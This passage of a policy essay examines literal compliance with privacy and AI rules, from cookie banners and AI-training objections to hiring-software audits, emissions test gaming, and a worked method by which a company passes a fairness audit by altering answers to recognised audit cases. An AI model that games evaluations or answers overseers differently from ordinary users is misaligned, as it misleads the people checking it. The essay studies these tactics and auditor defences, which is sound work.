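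Button colour and order mattered much less. Putting "accept" first raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and greying out the other buttons had no measurable further effect. Bielova and colleagues also found no significant effect from highlighting "accept". Highlighting "decline", however, doubled the rate of refusing or customising to 34%, perhaps because people aren't used to seeing that button highlighted. A regulator with limited staff would do better to look for hidden buttons than to dispute button colours.

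Website owners can reasonably reply that most people accept tracking even when nobody steers them. More than 60% of participants in Farronato and colleagues' study did so on a neutral banner. The researchers calculated that, if each site has to ask separately, consumers do best with a clear banner that treats closing it as acceptance. But their calculation leaves out any effect of one person's data on other people. They also found a much larger gain, of $3.70 per person per week, from letting people choose once in the browser, mainly because they would stop spending time on banners.

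It's also unclear whether a neutral banner reveals what people want. In the French experiment, 31% of participants said they weren't comfortable sharing their data in any way, but only 17% refused or customised on the neutral banner. Half of those who accepted said they did so out of habit. The banners people had seen earlier also influenced how they answered a neutral one on the third site, so a website that adopts equal buttons will still get answers shaped partly by the banners its visitors saw elsewhere.

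### Sites that ignore the answer

A consent banner can appear to follow the rules and still have no effect. When a visitor chooses, the consent platform is supposed to record the answer in a code that advertisers' software can read. The computer scientists Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos checked this code in 2020. According to Nouwens and colleagues, they found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a signal of consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They also found at least one violation on 54% of the 560 sites they examined more closely.

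Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, used a program to visit 97,090 websites popular in Europe. It read the buttons on each cookie banner with a language model and clicked each option in a separate visit. It then browsed a few pages, collected the cookies and used a second model to identify those that served analytics or advertising. Of the sites that let visitors refuse cookies, 65.4% probably still collected data from those who did.

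The word "probably" is necessary because a classifier inferred each cookie's purpose. Its precision was 98.6%, so few of the cookies it flagged should have been harmless. Popular websites were more likely to have a "reject" button and to state their purposes properly, but they were also more likely to ignore the visitor's choice. Judging compliance by the banner would therefore have wrongly ranked popular websites above less popular ones.

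None of this is literal compliance, because no reading of "consent" covers tracking a person who has just refused. The tracking needn't be deliberate, though. Utz and colleagues cite earlier research that found many banner products couldn't block cookies, or could only after the owner substantially modified the site. An owner might buy such a product, see the banner appear and assume that it also blocks cookies. Waldman's interviews suggested much the same about the compliance software that companies buy.

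### When France required equal ease

CNIL turned "freely given" into a nearly measurable rule. Its guidelines require that people can refuse with "the same degree of simplicity" as accepting, and it strongly recommends putting both options on the same screen. Its recommendation isn't binding, as Bielova and colleagues explain, and a company may comply with the law in other ways, but CNIL's decisions in individual cases are binding. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse.

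To find out what difference this made, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, 2026) reconstructed old banners from web archives. They sampled 11,364 websites in 30 countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

In France, the researchers saw no comparable jump after CNIL published its recommendation in January 2020, or after its grace period ended in March 2021. Following the fines, sites with a reject option increased by 16% by March 2022 and by another 22% by September, after Google had announced a new banner. Website owners seem to have waited for CNIL to issue penalties before adding the option.

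That is the best before-and-after evidence on the rule, but it has weaknesses. Only 81 French sites had a banner throughout the period, so an increase of 16% amounts to about a dozen sites at most. Reject buttons also spread elsewhere in Europe during 2022, and the campaign group noyb was sending complaints to website owners at around the same time. Dimova and colleagues counted a reject option on any page of the banner, although the fines were about the first page. (One of the researchers works for CNIL.)

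Across countries, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). This is hard to reconcile with the French timeline. One possible explanation is that regulators who publish guidance are also more active in other ways, and a correlation can't separate those effects. Guidance can also conflict between countries. The Italian regulator wrote that a visitor's first action on a site may serve only to give consent, never to refuse it, so a site owner who followed the Italian guidance would have built the banner that France penalised.

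Pressure on individual website owners seems to have worked better than waiting for consent banner platforms to change. In May 2021 noyb targeted 500 websites that used the platform OneTrust, and by August 42% of the problems it had raised were fixed. The platforms showed little response to regulators' actions. By September 2024, about 42% of the French banners had a reject option, but the researchers didn't test whether the sites obeyed it.

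### California's opt-out signal

California's privacy law has the opposite default, letting a covered business sell or share personal data until the person opts out. The state's regulations recognise Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that signals to each website that the visitor has opted out, so people don't have to opt out of every site separately. A covered business that receives the signal must stop selling and sharing the data, but it may still pass data to service providers that agree by contract not to use it for themselves. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the Attorney General accused it of ignoring such signals, among other things.

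This rule is far more concrete than "freely given" because it leaves sites no banner to design or button to hide. Yet when Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested three ways of opting out in *One String to Rule Them All*, each only slightly reduced advertising material, including tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit. Between August and November 2025, they visited 7,896 popular websites from addresses in California, once normally and then with each opt-out method: the browser signal, the sites' own banners, and opt-out codes that the researchers inserted into the pages.

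Part of the explanation is that a visitor's choice often doesn't reach advertisers. The advertising industry has its own codes for passing on that choice, but 82.7% of the advertisers in the study never received one. Earlier studies that Aziz and Wilson summarise found that about half of publishers using the older code failed to set it to "opted out" when the browser signal was on. Only 15% set the newer code correctly.

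These findings don't prove that 82.7% of the advertisers broke the law. Some of the websites may be too small for the law to cover, and an advertiser can load a pixel without selling what it learns. The browser also sends its signal with every request, so an advertiser could obey it without the industry's code. But another study compared advertisers' bids for people who had and hadn't opted out, and found that most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Advertisers would probably bid less for people who had opted out if they were discarding those people's data.

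The crawls can't show whether the rule improved anything, because they compare visits with and without the signal rather than the years before and after it became binding. They suggest that a precise duty isn't enough when nobody can see whether a company has complied. Any French visitor could notice a missing "reject" button, but a Californian who turns on the setting sees the same website as before. From 1 January 2027, another state law will require browsers to offer such a setting, which will make the signal available to many more people but won't make websites obey it.

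### Meta's choice between paying and consenting

Users can refuse cookies on a banner for free, but in November 2023 Meta made Facebook and Instagram users in Europe choose between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements. The subscription cost €9.99 a month, or €12.99 for those who subscribed on a phone.

Meta had run out of legal grounds other than consent for personalised advertising. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €390 million over its argument that such advertising was part of its contract with users. That July, the EU's Court of Justice held that users must be free to refuse data processing the service doesn't need, and that Meta must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta relied on that phrase, and its reading was credible, because the Court had clearly considered that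 some companies might charge, and several newspapers already did.

Critics answered that a choice isn't free if refusing costs about €120 a year. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that large platforms in most cases can't obtain valid consent if the only alternative is to pay. It suggested that they also offer a free version with less intrusive advertising. The Board didn't ban fees, and it said that whether a fee is "appropriate" should be assessed case by case.

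The first penalty came under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to get consent before they combine personal data across their services. They must also offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for not giving users that option between March and November 2024. Meta had offered a paid subscription, but the Commission didn't consider it equivalent to the free service. Meta's Joel Kaplan said the decision was in effect a multibillion-dollar tariff and would force the company to offer an inferior service. Meta challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

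Meta had already changed the offer in November 2024, when it cut prices by about 40% and added a free version with less personalised ads, some of which users couldn't skip. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had promised to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less data for less personalised ones. The Commission said it would then gather evidence on how the new choice worked. Britain's data protection regulator welcomed a consent-or-pay model that Meta introduced there in 2025 at a much lower price.

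The Commission has found a breach of the Digital Markets Act, but people still disagree in good faith about whether consent can ever be "freely given" under the GDPR when refusing requires a fee. The answer depends partly on what the offer is compared with. Compared with a free service that doesn't track people, the fee is a penalty for refusing. Meta compares the offer with having no service at all, since someone has to pay for the service, and on that view the subscription gives people an extra option.

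### Objecting to AI training

Developers that train models on people's posts have mostly avoided asking for consent. The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent for its "legitimate interests", unless people's own interests and rights outweigh them. People then have a right to object on grounds relating to their "particular situation". This reverses the default, so a company may use the posts of everyone who doesn't object.

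In the banner experiments by Utz and colleagues, almost nobody ticked every box when the boxes started out empty. Consenting to AI training is a different question from consenting to advertising, but a developer that needed active consent would probably lose most of its European data. Developers can fairly argue that a model trained without this data would handle European languages and culture less well, though critics can fairly reply that people's reluctance to agree is a reason to ask them.

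In 2024 Meta announced that it would train AI models on public posts from European adults, and offered an objection form that required people to explain how the processing affected them. This followed the GDPR's wording closely, since the right to object depends on a person's situation. But few people can say how training a model will affect them personally, and having to answer will deter many of them from objecting. After noyb complained in 11 countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan that June.

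Meta returned in 2025 with a simpler form and a promise to honour every objection. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May. It provisionally found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that users could protect themselves by objecting or making their posts private. Meta began training four days later. The ruling supports Meta's reading of the law, but it came from urgent proceedings in one country.

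X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok in May 2024 but did not offer an opt-out setting until July, and the setting was set to "allow" by default. A right to object is of little use to people who don't know that the processing has started. The Irish regulator took X to the High Court in August, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended in September when X made that promise permanent, so the court never ruled on whether X had broken the law. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the use of posts to train Grok.

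LinkedIn likewise switched on a training setting for members in the United States and elsewhere in September 2024, before it had updated its privacy policy. It initially left out the EU, and it suspended training on British members' data after the UK regulator raised concerns. In November 2025 it extended the practice to both, with advance notice and an opt-out. The Dutch regulator urged members to object before the start date. The timing matters because the opt-out applies only to future training, and a developer can't remove one person's posts from a trained model as easily as a website can delete a cookie.

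In general guidance issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training in some cases. It listed measures that would help a developer's case, including an opt-out that doesn't require reasons and a waiting period between announcing the training and starting it. Meta's second attempt had both, while X's original rollout had neither.

### The EU's proposed changes

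The EU may soon settle part of this dispute by changing the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other laws to reduce companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal would require a single-click way to refuse cookies. Websites would also have to respect choices that people make once in their browser, and browser makers would have to support this. Dimova and colleagues favour such a browser signal because it would give users more control and regulators less to inspect. California's experience suggests that regulators would still have to check what websites do when they receive the signal.

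The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. They want fewer cookie banners but have dropped the duty on browsers, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). That duty was the part of the proposal closest to the browser-level choice that did best in Farronato and colleagues' calculations.

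The Council's text would state expressly that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run their systems. KIberblick points out that many already do, so the main effect would be to make a contested practice more legally secure. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that campaigners see it as a blanket permission, and noyb's *KI* calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Commission's original proposal would at least give people an unconditional right to object, without the reasons that Meta's first form required.

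None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero found the groups in the European Parliament still far apart in October. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and then negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission.

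## What studies of audits and tests show

Outsiders can check a cookie banner with a browser, but few can check an employer's hiring software or an unreleased AI model, so legislators often require an audit or a test. A company may then pass the audit, or avoid it, without anyone learning much about the product. Researchers have studied this among New York employers, Indian factories and European carmakers, and computer scientists have calculated how few answers a company has to change to fool an auditor.

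### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit every year if they use certain software to screen applicants or decide on promotions. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can therefore publish a low ratio and keep using the software without violating this law, though other discrimination laws also apply.

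The law covers software only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview could therefore say the law doesn't apply, while another employer with the same software has to pay for an audit.

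For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

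The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, some may never have heard of the law, and some may have posted a report where the students didn't find it. Others may have decided that their software falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' e-mails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. That may well be true, but job seekers can't check it, and the law was meant to let them make an informed choice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could be different for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

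Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law for *Auditing Work* (2024). Drawing on those interviews, Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit, which would be a plain breach. An employer that reduces the weight of a software score so that the law no longer applies may be complying literally or relying more on human judgement.

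Groves and colleagues also found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. They blame industry lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies considered themselves exempt. The interviews are useful evidence about how the audits work, but they can't show how many employers withheld an audit. Auditors also have some reason to criticise the law, because a broader one would bring them more customers.

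### What the posted audits measured

The audits that employers did post contain less information about bias than they appear to. For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a team that included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union spent hundreds of hours collecting every public audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports.

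At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough for it to count towards the 53%. The later study also covered many more audits.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios, as the law allows. Suppose the software selected 100 of the 200 women counted in an audit, and half of the men. The women's ratio is 1. But if the software also rejected 100 women who didn't give their sex, the women's true selection rate would be 100 out of 300, and their ratio would be 0.67.

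Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. On the worst assumption, that all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is unlikely, but when the researchers assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the data still couldn't rule out a value below 0.8 for 28% of the ratios.

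The rules also let auditors use "test data" when an employer doesn't have enough real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and they define test data only as data that isn't historical. About 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores fit the definition, but they can't show whether the software is biased because the software didn't produce them.

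An audit of software that scores applicants can also miss bias among the top scorers. The required ratio compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 5%. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly everyone in the top 5% is a man. The auditor would then report a perfect ratio for sex even though the employer would interview almost no women.

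Employers may also pool their data with other employers that use the same software, so the audit an employer posts can include few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let an auditor leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the report discloses this. There are good reasons for some of these options, since a small employer might otherwise have too few applicants for a meaningful audit. But together they give employers several lawful ways to get a favourable result.

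### What the city's enforcers missed

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

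Both teams read the same companies' documents, so the difference probably comes from how carefully they read them. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Its shallow reviews fit Michael Power's argument that checkers drift towards confirming that paperwork exists. However, the 17 problems were only potential violations, and no court or agency has confirmed them.

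The department relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, but few people could have complained successfully. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. Applicants also seldom know that software rejected them. A regulator that waits for complaints under such a law will receive very few and can easily mistake this for compliance.

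The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software. Local Law 144 was still in force in August 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Changing who hires the auditor

Nobody tested the New York law against an alternative, so the studies of it show what went wrong but not what would fix it. Researchers ran such a test on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

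Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. As safeguards, auditors must renew their certification every two years, no team may audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the required measurements. Factory owners had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing in part that the regulator never followed up on them.

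For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years.

| | Ordinary system (240 factories) | Reformed system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
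| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who repeated the measurements | Nobody, except in a research check near the end of the second year | Independent engineers, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated measurements at some of the factories under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of the factories just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. The researchers concluded that auditors were inventing readings that would show compliance without attracting attention.

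Across all pollutants, ordinary audits were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers' measurements to show compliance. The reform cut this difference to around 5 points. As auditors became more honest, the pollution they reported rose by 0.10 standard deviations.

When the researchers surveyed the factories about six months after the last audits, actual pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limits. But few of them came into compliance. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also have been chance.

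A few very dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reason to believe the extreme readings, because the same factories had also polluted heavily before.

The trial can't show which part of the reform worked, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work separately. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat measurements. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, and auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it.

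Audit firms that worked in both groups were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the reformed group's factories, so the reform didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors were first rewarded for accuracy. But the researchers didn't assign the reward at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

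False readings break the rules outright, so they aren't literal compliance, but the trial is still relevant to AI. It shows how little formal safeguards achieved while the audited company chose and paid the auditor, and large AI developers will hire their own auditors under Illinois's new law. AI audits are harder to check, though. A second engineer can repeat a pollution measurement within days, using the same equipment and a settled method, but there is no comparably settled way to measure whether an AI model would evade its developer's controls. Repeating an AI auditor's tests could reveal invented results, but not that the auditor had honestly run the wrong tests.

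### Cars that do better in the laboratory

An honest measurement can also mislead if a company designs its product around the test. In 2009 the EU agreed to limit the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The official figures came from a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The procedure gave manufacturers many ways to lower their figures, such as starting with a fully charged battery and declaring a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

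A manufacturer that used these options had followed the test procedure, but its cars burned much more fuel on the road than the official figures implied. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real emissions were about 9% above the official figures for cars sold in 2001 and 42% above for those sold in 2015. The limits were meant to reduce emissions on the road, but part of the reduction appeared only in laboratory tests.

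Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, also document large increases in this gaming. Misleading ratings can lead people to buy the wrong car, but gaming the test costs manufacturers less than building a more efficient engine, and they may pass on some of the savings as lower prices. In the economists' simulations, the lower prices outweighed the harm from bad information over a wide range of assumptions, so buyers benefited overall even when they believed the misleading ratings.

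This result concerns car buyers, not the climate, which the limits were meant to protect. Gaming is also harder to stop when it leaves customers better off, because they have less reason to complain. People who pay for an unsafe AI model may likewise get it sooner and at a lower price, while other people bear much of the risk.

The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that such limits roughly triple what a firm gains by gaming when all its rivals are honest. An exaggerated rating already gave a carmaker an advantage with customers, and under the limits it also saved the carmaker money on compliance.

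Volkswagen broke the law with software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust while driving and found nitrogen oxides far above the American limits, which led to the company's admission in 2015.

From September 2017 the EU also required new car models to pass a test on public roads, which covers nitrogen oxides and particles. At first the EU allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Newer diesel cars emit much less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving than those approved before the test. Some of that improvement may be due to the Volkswagen scandal, which put pressure on the whole industry.

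Official carbon dioxide figures for cars still come from laboratory tests, which became more realistic in 2017. The EU now also collects data from fuel meters inside the cars. For cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel models emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids about 3.5 times as much. The official test assumes that people charge plug-in hybrids far more often than they do. The newer test narrowed the gap for ordinary cars, but manufacturers could still get very low official figures for plug-in hybrids.

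### Testing one model and releasing another

AI developers can create a similar gap by submitting one version of a model for evaluation and releasing another. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model and reported a high score on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

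Meta had mentioned the conversational tuning in its announcement, and it said that it experiments with many custom variants. LMArena replied that Meta's interpretation of its policy was not what it expected from developers, and changed the policy. Meta arguably complied with the letter of the old rules, but readers wanted to know how good the released model was, and the ranking was for a different model.

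That contest measured popularity, but the same thing could happen with a safety test. A developer might finish its tests and then keep training the model to make it more useful, so its system card would describe a slightly older version. This can happen innocently, because outside testers need time and companies keep improving a model until its release. Testing a different version can also make a test stricter. Safety testers often ask for a version without its usual filters, to find out what the model could do if someone got round them. Readers of a system card therefore need to know which version the testers had and what changed afterwards. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think, outsiders couldn't establish which model the company was running.

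### Passing an audit by changing a few answers

A company that can recognise an auditor's questions can answer them differently and leave the system unchanged for everyone else, without needing a second model. Computer scientists study this as a form of fairwashing, which means making a biased system look fair. In an earlier form, the company explains its system with a simple set of rules that reproduces most of the system's decisions but leaves out the discriminatory ones.

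Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove how many answers a company has to change. They consider a system that answers yes or no about each person, such as whether to interview an applicant. The auditor sends a fixed set of cases, sees only the answers, and compares the rate of "yes" in two groups. The company passes if the difference between the rates, *d*, is no larger than a tolerance, *ε*. The company knows which cases belong to the audit, can change any answer, and would fail if it answered truthfully. If the smaller group in the audit has *n* people, the number of answers the company must change is at least

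*(d − ε) × n*

rounded up to a whole number. The proof is short. Changing one answer moves the rate for that person's group by 1 divided by the size of the group, so no single change can reduce the difference by more than 1/*n*.

For example, an audit might cover 200 men and 200 women and allow a gap of 10 percentage points. The software would recommend 100 of the men and 60 of the women, a gap of 20 points. To cut the gap to 10 points, the company has to change (0.20 − 0.10) × 200 = 20 answers, so it sends back "yes" for 20 women the software rejected.

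| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers to the audit | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 20 points |
| Answers the company sends | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 10 points |
| Real applicants afterwards | 5,000 of 10,000 | 3,000 of 10,000 | 20 points |

The company passes by changing 5% of its answers, and the software treats real applicants as before. Cheating takes even fewer changes when one group is small. If the audit had 360 men and 40 women with the same selection rates, four changes would be enough. In an example from Godinot and colleagues, a company just outside the tolerance passes a 400-case audit by changing two answers.

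This is deception rather than literal compliance, unless the rules are so badly written that they ask only for a set of answers with a small difference. But a company could get much the same result without sending a false answer, by fixing its system only for the cases it expects the auditor to check. Meta reportedly did this with the advertisements that Japanese regulators searched for.

### How auditors can catch changed answers

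One defence is to include some control cases to which the auditor already knows the system's real answer, perhaps because somebody had submitted them earlier as an ordinary user. If the company changes one of those answers, the auditor has caught it. With *k* control cases, the chance of catching a company that changes a share *s* of its answers is

*1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ*

where *q* is the probability that the company fails to recognise a control case. In the example, *s* is 5%. If *q* is 80%, five control cases catch the company only 18% of the time, but 50 catch it 87% of the time. Control cases can be expensive to collect, however, and an auditor can't collect them this way if the company hasn't released the system.

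Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of cases. The company answers all of them, say 2,000, and commits to its answers so that it can't change them later. The auditor then picks 400 at random and retrieves those answers by a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which ones were picked. The company now has to make its answers look fair across all 2,000 cases.

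If half of the 2,000 cases are women, the company must change 100 answers to bring the overall difference down to 10 points. But the auditor's random selection could easily show a slightly larger difference, so the company would fail about half the time. By an ordinary sampling calculation, it would have to change about 175 answers to pass 95% of the time. That is nearly nine times as many changes as before, but the set is five times as large, so the share of changed answers rises only from 5% to about 9%. With five control cases, the auditor would then catch the company 30% of the time instead of 18%.

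This moderate improvement fits the paper's own results. Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to data on credit, criminal justice and hate speech, and found that hiding the audit often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, the chance of detection remained very small even with 50 control cases.

The paper describes the method as forcing a deceptive company to make many more changes, but its main theorem about the method only gives a number of changes that would be enough for the company to pass reliably. The theorem doesn't prove that the company couldn't pass with fewer. The method also can't show that the answers came from the system that the public uses. A company could run a fairer model on all 2,000 cases and keep its old one for real applicants, and only the control cases would reveal this.

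*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests a different defence against a company that sees all the questions at once and adjusts its answers until they look fair. Before the audit, the auditor works out what answers an honest system would plausibly give, and is then suspicious of answers that don't fit. According to Godinot and colleagues, this can detect manipulation as long as the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects. If it does, it can choose false answers that look both fair and plausible.

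A company may also answer honestly and then change its system after the audit. Some researchers call an audit manipulation-proof if such a change could make only a small difference to the result. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) sets out the conditions, following earlier work by Yan and Zhang. The auditor has to know what general type of model the company uses, and the company must keep giving the same answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor then considers every model of that type that would have given those answers. If they all have nearly the same level of bias, the company can't switch to a much more biased one without changing an answer.

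The guarantee is useful for simple models, because their answers to some questions restrict their answers to other questions. A very flexible model could give the same 400 answers and behave quite differently towards everyone else, so an auditor would have to ask about nearly every possible case to obtain the guarantee. Frontier models are extremely flexible, and their developers often update them, so even the old answers may change.

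## How to write requirements that are harder to satisfy on paper alone

Drafters can word a requirement to make merely literal compliance harder. Each technique blocks only some of the five ways of complying literally, and most give someone more power to decide what the words mean. Courts have hardly begun to interpret AI safety laws, so the evidence comes mainly from tax, competition and online safety law.

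### A general duty with specific rules under it

A legislature can impose a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care to keep a model from harming outsiders, and list specific rules under it as minimum steps. Regulators can easily check the rules, and the broad duty covers conduct that the rules miss, so a company gains less by staying just outside a definition.

Introducing a list with the word "including" can keep a requirement from being limited to the listed cases. If SB 53 had required developers to report any serious loss of control over a model, "including" the kinds of incident it now lists, state officials could hardly have concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the requirement. But the state would also receive more reports of marginal cases, and developers would argue about what counts as serious.

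Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin mainly with principles for frontier AI and add more rules over time. They prefer to start with principles, despite the cost and uncertainty, because detailed rules can soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Under their proposal, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise.

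Schuett and colleagues argue for this without testing the two approaches, and they list seven assumptions that the argument depends on. Several are easy to accept, for example that the risks are changing quickly and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Two others seem to conflict. Regulators are assumed to have limited expertise and information, but also to be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both can be true, because an inspector may recognise poor monitoring without knowing how to specify good monitoring. But the inspector has to see the monitoring to judge it, so the principles won't work well without close oversight. SB 53 has loosely worded duties but provides for little routine oversight of how companies carry them out.

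The chapter also assumes that developers can cope with uncertainty about the law. That is more plausible for a company with a large legal department than for a start-up that has just crossed a threshold. Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who rejects their assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

### Stating what a clause is for

Purposive interpretation means choosing the reading that serves a provision's aim when its wording allows more than one. It is most useful when a company provides what the provision requires but in a useless form, as X did with its advertisement search tool.

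The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal analysis of the part of the Code that covers who is responsible for risk inside a company. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires providers to define and allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and giving assurance about it. The analysis starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, and *effet utile*, under which a provision should have a practical effect.

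Suppose a company gives the assurance role to an employee who has no staff and can't see the test results. The company has arguably "allocated" the responsibility, but Measure 8.2 rules out this appointment by requiring the company to give people in these roles appropriate resources, including access to information. Without Measure 8.2, a regulator could reach the same conclusion from the purpose of assigning the role, since nobody can give assurance about results they haven't seen.

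The analysis ends with recommendations, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Companies will find a checklist easier to use than a discussion of purposes, but they may also treat it as a new set of rules, as the firms McBarnet studied did with guidance on accounting principles.

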